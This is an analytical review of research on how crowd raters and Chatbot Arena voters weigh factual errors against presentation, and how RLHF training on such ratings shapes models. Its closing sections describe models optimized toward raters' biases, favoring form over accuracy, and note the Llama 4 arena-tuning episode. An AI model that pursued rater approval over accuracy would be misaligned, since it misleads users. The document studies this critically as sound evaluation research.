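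The win rates are better evidence for defenders of crowd preferences, since voters and experts all considered GPT-4-Turbo the stronger model. Voters gave the weaker models more wins than the experts did, as one would expect if some voters overlooked errors and others voted carelessly. But the check covered only lopsided matches, and Arena's ranking matters most when two models are close.

An earlier paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), doesn't fill this gap because its two groups of people judged answers to different questions. One group was 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, and the other cast votes from 2,114 internet addresses. The researchers compared each group with AI judges.

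Crowd preferences seem to stay consistent over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher too. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. A developer who compares this year's approval scores with last year's could mistake pickier users for a worse model, but pairwise comparisons avoid this problem. However, voters can also be consistently biased, so this stability doesn't show that they chose the more accurate answers.

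### Format, tone and the Llama 4 episode

The main criticism of public voting is that a chatbot can win votes through presentation. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on leaderboards, earlier research shows that preference votes favor answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain qualities such as factual correctness and honesty.

Arena's own operators have found that presentation matters. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported that very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but cautioned that cheerful replies may also be better in other ways. LMArena already offered a second ranking that adjusts statistically for length and formatting, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They still treated style as more than a nuisance, writing that "it's not just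 what you say, but how you say it."

The same month, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place Arena ranking. That ranking belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had customized. LMArena released more than 2,000 of that version's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The public version later ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

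LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version to the site and changed its policies. It treated the problem as one of disclosure, and in a sense the votes worked, because people did prefer the experimental version. Style also may not explain the whole difference between the two versions, since adjusting for length and formatting moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth, as The Decoder reported. But second place was little basis for inferring better reasoning or accuracy.

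*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published that April, raised a related concern about companies that test many private versions and publish only the best result. Some versions score well by luck, so choosing the highest score exaggerates a model's quality. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected a claim that this could add 100 points or more, because the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time instead of half.

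LMArena promised to label some early scores as provisional, and argued that any sizable gain has to come from "substantial model improvements". New votes remove the effect of luck, but not of a preference that new voters share with earlier ones. A company that tests many versions can therefore find the one whose tone people like best, and its advantage will last as new votes come in. Developers who train models on such votes may reinforce the same habits.

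Whether a preference for formatting is a bias remains unclear. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. After they accounted for the model, answer length and other features, answers with one standard deviation more bold text, a typical difference, had 11% higher odds of winning. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with more bold text would win 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. An advantage that small would be hard to detect with nine voters, but with 8,000 votes the answer with more bold text would almost certainly come out ahead.

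Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Adjustment didn't clearly bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, which it should have done if formatting had only misled voters. The original ranking's correlation with a broad index of test results was 0.72, compared with 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The data were too limited to establish that adjusting for formatting made any difference. Better models may organize their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some of their real advantage.

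The link between bold text and winning votes was also much weaker in longer conversations. Answers with bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. People who keep talking to a chatbot may learn more about the content of its answers, or they may have different questions. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that changes an answer's presentation but not its content.

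## Whether raters lack attention, calibration or knowledge

A rater who gives a false but fluent paragraph a high score may have skimmed it. Another may read every word but misunderstand what a good score means or what to expect from a machine. A third may not know that the paragraph is false. Better pay and more time should help raters who lack attention. Raters who lack calibration need examples, feedback or texts to compare. Only expertise or a tool that supplies the facts will help those who lack knowledge.

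### How much of a reply raters read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text on the screen, so that workers had to move the mouse over words to read them. Each of 300 Prolific workers chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies for ten different prompts. Three workers judged each pair.

Workers seldom skipped the beginning of a reply, but they skipped more toward the end. On average, they missed 21.7 words in the reply they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The researchers suspect that workers often recognized the worse reply early and stopped reading. Workers who stop early may miss errors, which were more common near the end of the biographies that Min and colleagues checked.

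In 54% of trials, workers went back to something they had already read. In 38% of trials they returned to the reply they chose, but in only 26% did they return to the prompt, although they needed the prompt to check whether a reply answered it.

Skimming doesn't seem to explain why workers disagreed, however. Workers who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Nobody gets close to 100%, because readers pass over words such as "the" too quickly for them to count as read. Workers who disagreed also read slightly more slowly and were more likely to go back and forth between the replies, so extra time may mean that the choice was hard rather than that the worker was careful.

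There was no answer key, so we can't tell whether people who read more chose better. Showing only a little text at a time may also have changed how people read. Some pilot participants said it helped them concentrate, so workers on an ordinary task may skim more.

### Finding attentive workers

Another way to test the attention explanation is to select careful workers and see whether their ratings improve. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied instructions and examples, then answered yes-or-no questions about six qualities of three summaries. Sixty-two failed an attention check that told them which answers to select. Only 26 did well enough to continue, and 12 of those finished the next stage, rating 40 more summaries. The search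 cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12.

These workers agreed with one another well. Eight of them completed a later task, in which they rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, and their alpha was 0.53. Alpha was 0.08 for 276 workers who had met only the usual entry conditions.

The selected workers' agreement with experts is much less certain. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated with the experts' at 0.03, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to fairly good agreement. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts' judgments were at least predictable.

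If the workers did differ from the experts, lack of knowledge is an unlikely reason, because both summaries were on the screen. The workers may have paid attention but used the scale differently. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues later addressed this risk by admitting only workers whose scores matched an expert's.

Zhang and colleagues also filtered ordinary workers after the tasks were done, keeping those who had completed at least three and had spent longer on them than the reading should take. Only 25 workers remained, and they agreed no better than before. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, by contrast, filtering by the time between submissions brought scores for human stories close to those the teachers gave.

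### What workers say about time and pay

Workers' own accounts suggest why time on a task is a poor measure of attention. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Of these workers, 41.5% said that when a task has a minimum time, they spend the extra minutes on other things. The researchers also quote a worker on Reddit who finished such a survey, made lunch, checked messages and then submitted it.

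Workers' answers suggest that pay is more promising. 73.0% said bonuses would make them try harder, and 49.3% said the same of higher regular pay. But some trusted bonuses only from researchers with a good reputation. Very high pay can also backfire, one worker explained, because people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues recommend about $15 an hour.

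Effort alone may not make raters more accurate. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, a bonus for accuracy didn't help people recognize AI-written profiles. Someone with the wrong idea of how machines write can apply it carefully and still misjudge the text.

Some of the workers' complaints were about calibration. When a question confused them, 69.1% wanted to know its purpose, and one worker said that researchers' examples were often "super basic, obvious". Almost a third said that how hard a task was to understand affected how much effort they put in. A vague task can therefore make raters less attentive as well as unsure what to look for.

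### Examples, feedback and practice

Two earlier results support the calibration explanation, the first more strongly. Untrained workers recognized GPT-2's weaknesses much better when they saw a human story beside the generated one, but Clark and colleagues found that brief training with examples raised accuracy only slightly.

*Real or Fake Text?* allowed much more practice. University students in an artificial intelligence course played the guessing game that Clark and colleagues had liked. They read ten-sentence passages one sentence at a time and tried to stop where a language model, often GPT-2 XL, took over. They earned five points for the right sentence and one point less for each sentence they were late, but nothing if they stopped too early. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

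The game revealed the answer after every round, so all players received feedback. One group earned course credit for playing for half an hour, regardless of score. They didn't improve with practice (the correlation between experience and score was −0.05). The other group earned credit according to their points and received a detailed guide to the errors that models make. This group improved with practice, with a correlation of 0.53.

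Feedback alone was therefore not enough in this study. The second group received the incentive and the guide together, so we can't tell whether it improved by trying harder or by learning what to look for. In a survey afterward, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score. That favors calibration, although the most motivated players were probably also the most likely to read it.

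Some of the players' mistakes had little to do with understanding language models. As a check, the researchers included passages that switched to a different news article. They expected players to spot the switch easily, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5. Some must have stopped too early or missed the abrupt change of subject.

Players' scores also varied with the reason they gave. Random guessing would have earned an average of 1.31 points. Players averaged 2.57 when they cited a failure of common sense and 2.53 when they cited irrelevance, but only 1.78 when they cited grammar, the least reliable reason on the list.

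Feedback was enough to improve raters' accuracy in Milička and colleagues' Czech study, where each further pair of texts raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%. Average confidence was similar with feedback (4.2 out of 7) and without it (4.3). But participants without feedback were right less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating, a problem that largely disappeared with feedback. Keeping only the answers that untrained raters feel sure about could therefore make a study's results worse.

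Practice may help people check facts too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had Prolific workers with web access judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The workers' accuracy was 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had gained experience. Some of the gain may have come from reusing the same sentences, or from better workers being more likely to return.

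### Knowing how models write

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* provides the strongest evidence that knowledge matters for detection. Five experienced users of language models caught more than 90% of GPT-4o's articles, while four inexperienced people did little better than guessing. Everyone earned $2 per article and had to write a paragraph explaining each answer, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap.

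Nine people are too few to show how common this skill is, and the researchers deliberately looked for people who had it. One of the first five people they tested was almost perfect, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four also did well on the same articles, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

The five experts then judged articles from other models, 300 in all. Their majority vote was wrong only once, even though the researchers had told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid the experts' usual clues in some articles. Individual experts were less dependable. One caught 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 16.7% of o1-pro's, and none of those written to avoid detection. This expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

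The experts relied heavily on form, mentioning vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%. The inexperienced readers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

Judging authorship by form can therefore work, because a writer's habits are evidence of who the writer is. But a model may use "testament" in a true sentence or a false one, so recognizing the word doesn't help a reader decide whether a date in the same sentence is right. The researchers didn't study factual accuracy, and the expert annotators rarely used it as a clue. They might be no better than anyone else at checking facts.

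Their knowledge also resembled calibration, because they gained it from experience with machine-written text. Crowd workers could presumably learn the same clues, but they would have to update them as models change.

### When raters don't know the facts

Subject knowledge matters more when a rater has to judge whether something is true, and higher pay is unlikely to supply that knowledge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave Prolific workers questions from several tests. Individual workers answered 38.3% correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 9.5% on the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

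But the workers were also right only 51.5% of the time on difficult questions about long passages, even though the passages contained the information they needed. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, scored 80.6%. Patience and careful reading probably mattered more than expertise. The workers answered questions rather than rating text, but checking a summary against a long article requires similar reading.

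### Sources, explanations and critiques

A tool can supply a fact that the rater doesn't know or point out something the rater has skipped. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries that covered one aspect of a text. With these critiques, people reported about 50% more flaws. They also found 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted in deliberately misleading summaries. Most of the flaws reported with help came directly from the model. Since people had access to the source text, the critiques mainly made up for limited attention.

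*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of helping crowd workers judge claims that a reader has to look up. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims.

| Help | Accuracy, all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
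|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The passages and ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy by about the same amount, so lack of knowledge had evidently limited these workers' accuracy. But workers who saw a wrong explanation did worse than those who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Showing both the passages and the explanation was no better than showing the passages alone.

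Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more accurate tool. Their AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the Gemini sentences, so they focused on 280 where its confidence was low. Workers who did their own research averaged 69.3% accuracy on these. Showing workers search results and quotations selected by the AI raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped workers when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, and produced no significant gain overall.

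The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of workers who saw the selected evidence. It reached 91.3% on the full set of sentences. In the later round, however, the evidence did not help the more experienced workers, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Help that makes up for inexperience can evidently distract people once they have learned the task.

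Raters also have to read the evidence for it to help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a claim or do more research. Two source documents were available in the same window. Workers most often named these documents as the most useful information, but consulted them less when the AI also gave an explanation. They cite an earlier study in which people followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time, so putting the evidence on the page probably helps.

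Overreliance remains a problem with newer models. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed workers its two most likely answers with explanations. The workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong, so workers had mostly adopted good suggestions rather than caught bad ones. Xu and colleagues also warn that an AI overseer may miss the same errors as the model it is checking, in which case a rater who relies on it would miss them too.

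### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study here varied attention, calibration and knowledge separately on the same texts. A researcher could do so by planting two kinds of error in accurate, fluent articles: contradictions between two sentences, which anyone can find by reading closely, and false dates or names, which most people would have to look up. Leaving some articles unchanged would show how often raters report errors that aren't there.

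The researcher would then randomly give some crowd workers a bonus for accurate marks, some a set of scored example articles, and some a page of relevant sources. Other workers would get each combination of these, or none. Everyone would mark errors and then score the article. The explanations predict different results:

| What workers receive | Contradictions found | False dates and names found | Scores, given the errors found |
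|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for accuracy | More | Little change | Little change |
| Scored examples | Little change | Little change | Closer to the experts' |
| Relevant sources | Little change | More | Little change |

The examples should contain neither kind of planted error, or they would also teach workers where to look. The researcher should also record what people read, as de Langis and colleagues did, because if the bonus doesn't change their reading, the experiment hasn't tested attention.

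Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors found would take about 385 independent judgments in each of the two groups compared. The combinations matter too, because if sources help only the workers who also have a bonus, raters lack both knowledge and a reason to use the sources.

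## Whether overall scores register factual errors

Researchers have run simpler versions of this experiment, in which raters score or compare answers that contain known factual errors. These studies test judgment of content more directly than authorship guesses do, because a researcher who puts three false claims into one of two otherwise similar answers knows which answer is better and why. Raters who choose the answer with the false claims have either missed the errors or decided that they don't matter much.

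Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make on their own, so other researchers have ordinary responses fact-checked instead. The errors found this way are realistic, but responses with false claims may also be worse in other ways, which makes it harder to tell what the raters reacted to.

### Errors planted in GPT-4's answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in 12 ways each. They left out math, coding and creative writing so that an ordinary reader could judge the answers. Six versions of each answer were about 100 words long. One of these was correct, and each of the others had a different flaw: one minor factual error, about three minor factual errors, about three major factual errors, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. The other six versions had the same features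 in about 50 words. Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that didn't follow the instructions.

Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Major errors included bad advice. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", an imaginary combination of flute playing and yoga. A reader without medical training could doubt this advice. The ungrammatical answer to the same question gave sensible advice in sentences such as "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

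Pairing each of the 12 versions with every other, in both orders, gives 5,280 comparisons over the 40 questions (12 × 11 × 40). For each pair, a Mechanical Turk worker chose the better answer or declared a tie. The 377 workers were all in the United States and had completed over 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but most people need most of a minute to read two 100-word answers, so a worker could follow this rule without finishing either answer.

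Twenty experts judged 200 of the same comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They weren't specialists in the questions' subjects. Wu and Aji counted anyone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country as an expert.

### Elo ratings and win rates

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. Each kind of answer is a player and starts at 1000. On the same 400-point scale as Chatbot Arena's ratings, player A's expected score against player B is

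E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (actual score − E)

Two players rated 1000 each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. A player with an expected score of 0.83 gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 27 for a loss. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, so the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders.

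The first formula also converts the published ratings back into win rates. The table shows these win rates for the 100-word answers, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Answer | Crowd's rating | Correct answer beats it (crowd) | Experts' rating | Correct answer beats it (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | | 1162 | |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 52% | 1137 | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 58% | 1024 | 69% |
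| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 59% | 892 | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 57% | 1138 | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 61% | 1108 | 58% |

The crowd preferred the correct answer to the one with major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts. The crowd also penalized bad grammar about as much as major errors. The answer with major errors would beat the one with bad grammar 51% of the time according to the crowd's ratings, and 22% of the time according to the experts'. The crowd rated a correct answer cut to half its length lower than the one with major errors.

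Careless workers are one possible explanation, since random choices pull every win rate toward 50%. About 70% of the choices would have to be random to reduce the experts' 83% to the crowd's 59%. But the same amount of randomness would reduce the experts' 58% for grammar to about 52%, and the crowd's figure was 61%. Carelessness can explain why the crowd's ratings are close together, but it doesn't easily explain why the crowd's figures for major errors and bad grammar were nearly equal.

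The experts' percentages are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons. With 66 possible pairs of answer types, that is about three comparisons per pair and 33 per type. By a rough calculation, the gap between two expert ratings has a margin of error of about 150 points either way. The experts' gap between correct answers and those with major errors was 270 points, and even at the low end of that margin, 120 points, it would be well above the crowd's 66-point gap. Smaller differences, such as the experts' preference for good spelling, could easily be due to chance.

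Language models also penalized bad grammar heavily. As a judge, GPT-4 rated correct answers far above those with major factual errors (1482 against 861), but it rated the ungrammatical answers even lower, at 771.

### Asking about accuracy separately

To check whether workers had noticed the errors but cared more about other qualities, Wu and Aji had raters compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the short correct answers received an Elo rating of 963 from the crowd and the short answers with several major errors received 955, which means the correct answer would win only 51% of the time. Wu and Aji found that rating accuracy separately did not significantly improve the crowd's judgments. Most of these workers had apparently missed the errors.

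The crowd workers weren't good at judging form either. On language, they rated the correct answers 1036 and the ungrammatical ones 991, which gives the correct answers a win rate of only 56%. The workers seem to have read quickly and noticed few errors in grammar or fact, so the results don't show that they checked grammar carefully and ignored facts.

Wu and Aji's section heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" goes further than their evidence, which comes from untrained workers on one platform. Workers in other studies found many factual errors after passing an entrance test and when the task required them to mark the wrong words.

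### Errors in ordinary responses

The first study by Hosking and colleagues examined errors that models had made on their own. It covered 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models from 2023 had written most of them, and the rest were references written by people. One group of Prolific workers marked which of ten types of error each text had, including factual errors, misstatements of the request, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated each text overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Because the groups were separate, the list of errors couldn't influence the overall ratings.

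The researchers then used regression to estimate how many points each type of error takes off the overall rating:

overall rating ≈ baseline − (weight 1 × error 1) − (weight 2 × error 2) − …

where each error counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Refusal had by far the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of the request also lowered the rating, but much less. Six of the ten types had some weight.

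The four error types with no weight, which included bad grammar and harmful content, were also the rarest. Hosking and colleagues used lasso regression, which shrinks every weight, especially those of rare errors, and sets the weakest to zero. In the usual version of the method, with the setting they chose, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the rating by about a full point to get any weight. Bad grammar could therefore have no weight because these models seldom produced it, even if raters object to it. Shrinkage doesn't explain the low weight of factual errors, however. Workers marked refusals in about 2% of texts and factual errors in about 6%, so shrinkage should have reduced the weight of refusals more.

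Raters may be right to give factual errors little weight. Someone who asks for a product description and gets a refusal has nothing to use, while a description with one wrong measurement may need only a small correction. The study had no overall ratings from experts to show how much a factual error should lower a score, so Wu and Aji's comparison with experts is better evidence that crowds give errors too little weight.

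The regression also relied on workers to find the errors, and they missed most of them. In a follow-up with new responses, workers marked factual errors in 4.3% of the responses written without special style instructions, while the authors found them in 20.3%. For misstatements of the request, the figures were 5.0% and 15.2%. The authors' percentages come from only about 60 responses, but the difference is large.

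The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes answering seven questions about each of two responses. That left little time to look anything up. The workers who gave only overall ratings received half as much per pair and weren't told to check facts. They probably noticed even fewer errors, and errors they didn't notice couldn't directly lower their ratings.

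Asking people to look for errors may make their overall ratings more sensitive to those errors. Overall ratings from the workers who marked errors correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than ratings from the workers who weren't asked to mark them. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to the first group having a list of errors to consider. The correlation may also be stronger partly because a person who dislikes a response can both lower its rating and mark more errors in it.

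### Responses to the wrong request

Hosking and colleagues saw this halo effect when they showed workers responses that belonged to a different request. An accurate news summary is useless to someone who asked for a sloe gin recipe, but it is still accurate. Workers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these mismatched responses. They didn't rate them worse for repetition, refusal or formatting, so the bad impression affected only some of their answers.

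Workers rated the mismatched responses lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying some attention. But this doesn't show that they read closely, because a glance is enough to see that a news summary isn't a recipe. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type of error. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

Factual errors may affect these overall ratings even less than the regression weight suggests, because some of the marks for factual errors are mistaken. If one worker called a response false because they disliked it, and another gave it a low rating for the same reason, factual errors would appear to lower the rating even if neither worker had checked a fact.

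### Medical answers graded by physicians

A later study found a similarly small penalty for errors in medical advice, where they can do harm. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from an online health service. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a mixture of high-accuracy, low-accuracy and doctor-written answers, without saying which was which.

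| Answers | Called valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Participants rated the less accurate answers lower on every measure, but only slightly. They rated the doctors' answers lowest and found them harder to understand. The doctors' writing may be part of the reason, since some had evidently typed in a hurry. For example, one answer about taping fingers misspells "circulation" as "circulaiton".

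The physicians' grades are an imperfect standard. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if most of the physicians answered only "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than inaccurate. The physicians also apparently knew that a machine had written the answers, and Shekar and colleagues found that physicians graded AI answers more harshly when they knew the source. In the same study, six other physicians who didn't know the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'.

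### Votes on newer models

The pattern persists with stronger models, although voters do fairly well when an answer is simply right or wrong. *Who Defines "Best"?* examines votes that LMArena collected on 53 models between April and July 2025. The researchers selected 2,773 math questions with definite answers, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash check the responses, and kept the 2,143 cases in which the two checkers agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time.

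The other 26% may include ties, so voters may have preferred the wrong answer in fewer than 26% of cases. If there were no ties, 74% corresponds to an Elo gap of about 180 points. In Wu and Aji's study, the gap between correct answers and those with major errors was 66 points for the crowd and 270 for experts. But voters have an advantage in math, because the final answer is usually the main thing they asked for and some may already know it. Their mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or exact calculations, such as taxes and discounts. Leaving out cases where the checkers disagreed may also have removed some of the hardest problems.

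Voters have more trouble spotting errors when they would need to open a source to find them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Responses with more supporting citations won more often (a coefficient of 0.29 in their statistical model), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

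These are correlations, and responses with many citations may be better in other ways. There may also have been too few contradictory citations to show an effect. Still, if voters had regularly opened the links, they should have favored responses with supporting citations much more than those with irrelevant ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators likewise treated dense answers with many references as better and overlooked factual errors in them.

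Another result from Miroyan and colleagues is more favorable to voters. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on LMArena's general site and hid the citations, which left voters only the text to judge. Voters showed no significant preference overall, but they preferred the version with search on questions that asked for a fact. However, answers based on a search typically contained more exact figures, dates and names, so voters may have rewarded detail without knowing whether it was correct.

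Giving raters the source material doesn't remove the problem. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of answers with the relevant background provided. They called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. When they had a preference, it agreed with an automatic correctness score in 41 of 57 cases (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%).

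Many conversations also give users few facts to judge. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found only 12 responses with factual claims, because people mostly wanted recommendations, emotional support or answers to general questions. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, and two users chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing a model until it made something up.

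In most of these comparisons, the more accurate answer scored higher. Overall scores therefore do reflect factual errors, but crowds often give errors much less weight than careful readers do, partly because crowds don't notice them. None of the studies of newer models planted errors in otherwise matched answers, so it is hard to say whether the penalty for errors has grown or shrunk since 2023.

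On questions that most people get wrong, raters can agree with false answers more often than with correct ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. When a language model gave an answer without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 67.2% of the time if it was right and 78.2% of the time if it was wrong. They were also more confident after seeing a wrong answer and spent less time on the question. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions and don't expect it to hold in general. Even so, raters who hold a common misconception have no reason to lower the score of a false answer that matches it.

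## What training on such ratings does to a model

Ratings that give factual errors too little weight can mislead a researcher comparing models. They can do more damage when a developer trains on them, because the model then changes to suit the raters. Whether it becomes less accurate depends on how often the better-presented answer is also the less accurate one. Some experiments have found a drop in accuracy and others have not.

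### From choices to rewards

The reward model in RLHF gives each answer a number, r, and the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one a rater will choose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the standard formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses a given text over another is 50% if their rewards are equal and 73% if its reward is one unit higher. During training, developers adjust the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made.

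Suppose raters weigh form at 1.0 and content at 0.2, and answer A is one unit better than B in form but two units worse in content. A's reward is higher by 1.0 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so raters prefer A about 65% of the time. If they weighed both at 1.0, they would prefer A only 27% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings learns the weights the raters actually used, even if the researcher intended different ones.

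The next stage of training can exaggerate the preference. When developers train the text-generating model on these rewards, they subtract a penalty if it drifts away from the model they started with. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

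where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the invented raters. In each case, the model can write only two answers and starts out equally likely to write either.

| β | Writes the answer with better form and worse content | Writes the answer with equal form and content one unit better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 88% |

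With a weak penalty, a model can almost always write an answer that a third of raters would have rejected. But training on biased ratings can still improve accuracy because, as the last column shows, even a small weight on content favors the better answer when two answers are equally well written. The training does damage when the better-written answer has worse content.

Ziegler and colleagues found that a training run of the usual length fell significantly short of this ideal, though more training largely closed the gap.

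### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Workers from the labeling company Scale AI read each text and picked the best of four summaries. The researchers collected about 60,000 of these choices for each kind of text and kept retraining the reward model as new choices arrived.

The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labelers nevertheless preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the source slightly more than the models' summaries.

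Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and counted those that made only claims supported by the source:

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitating human summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitating, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

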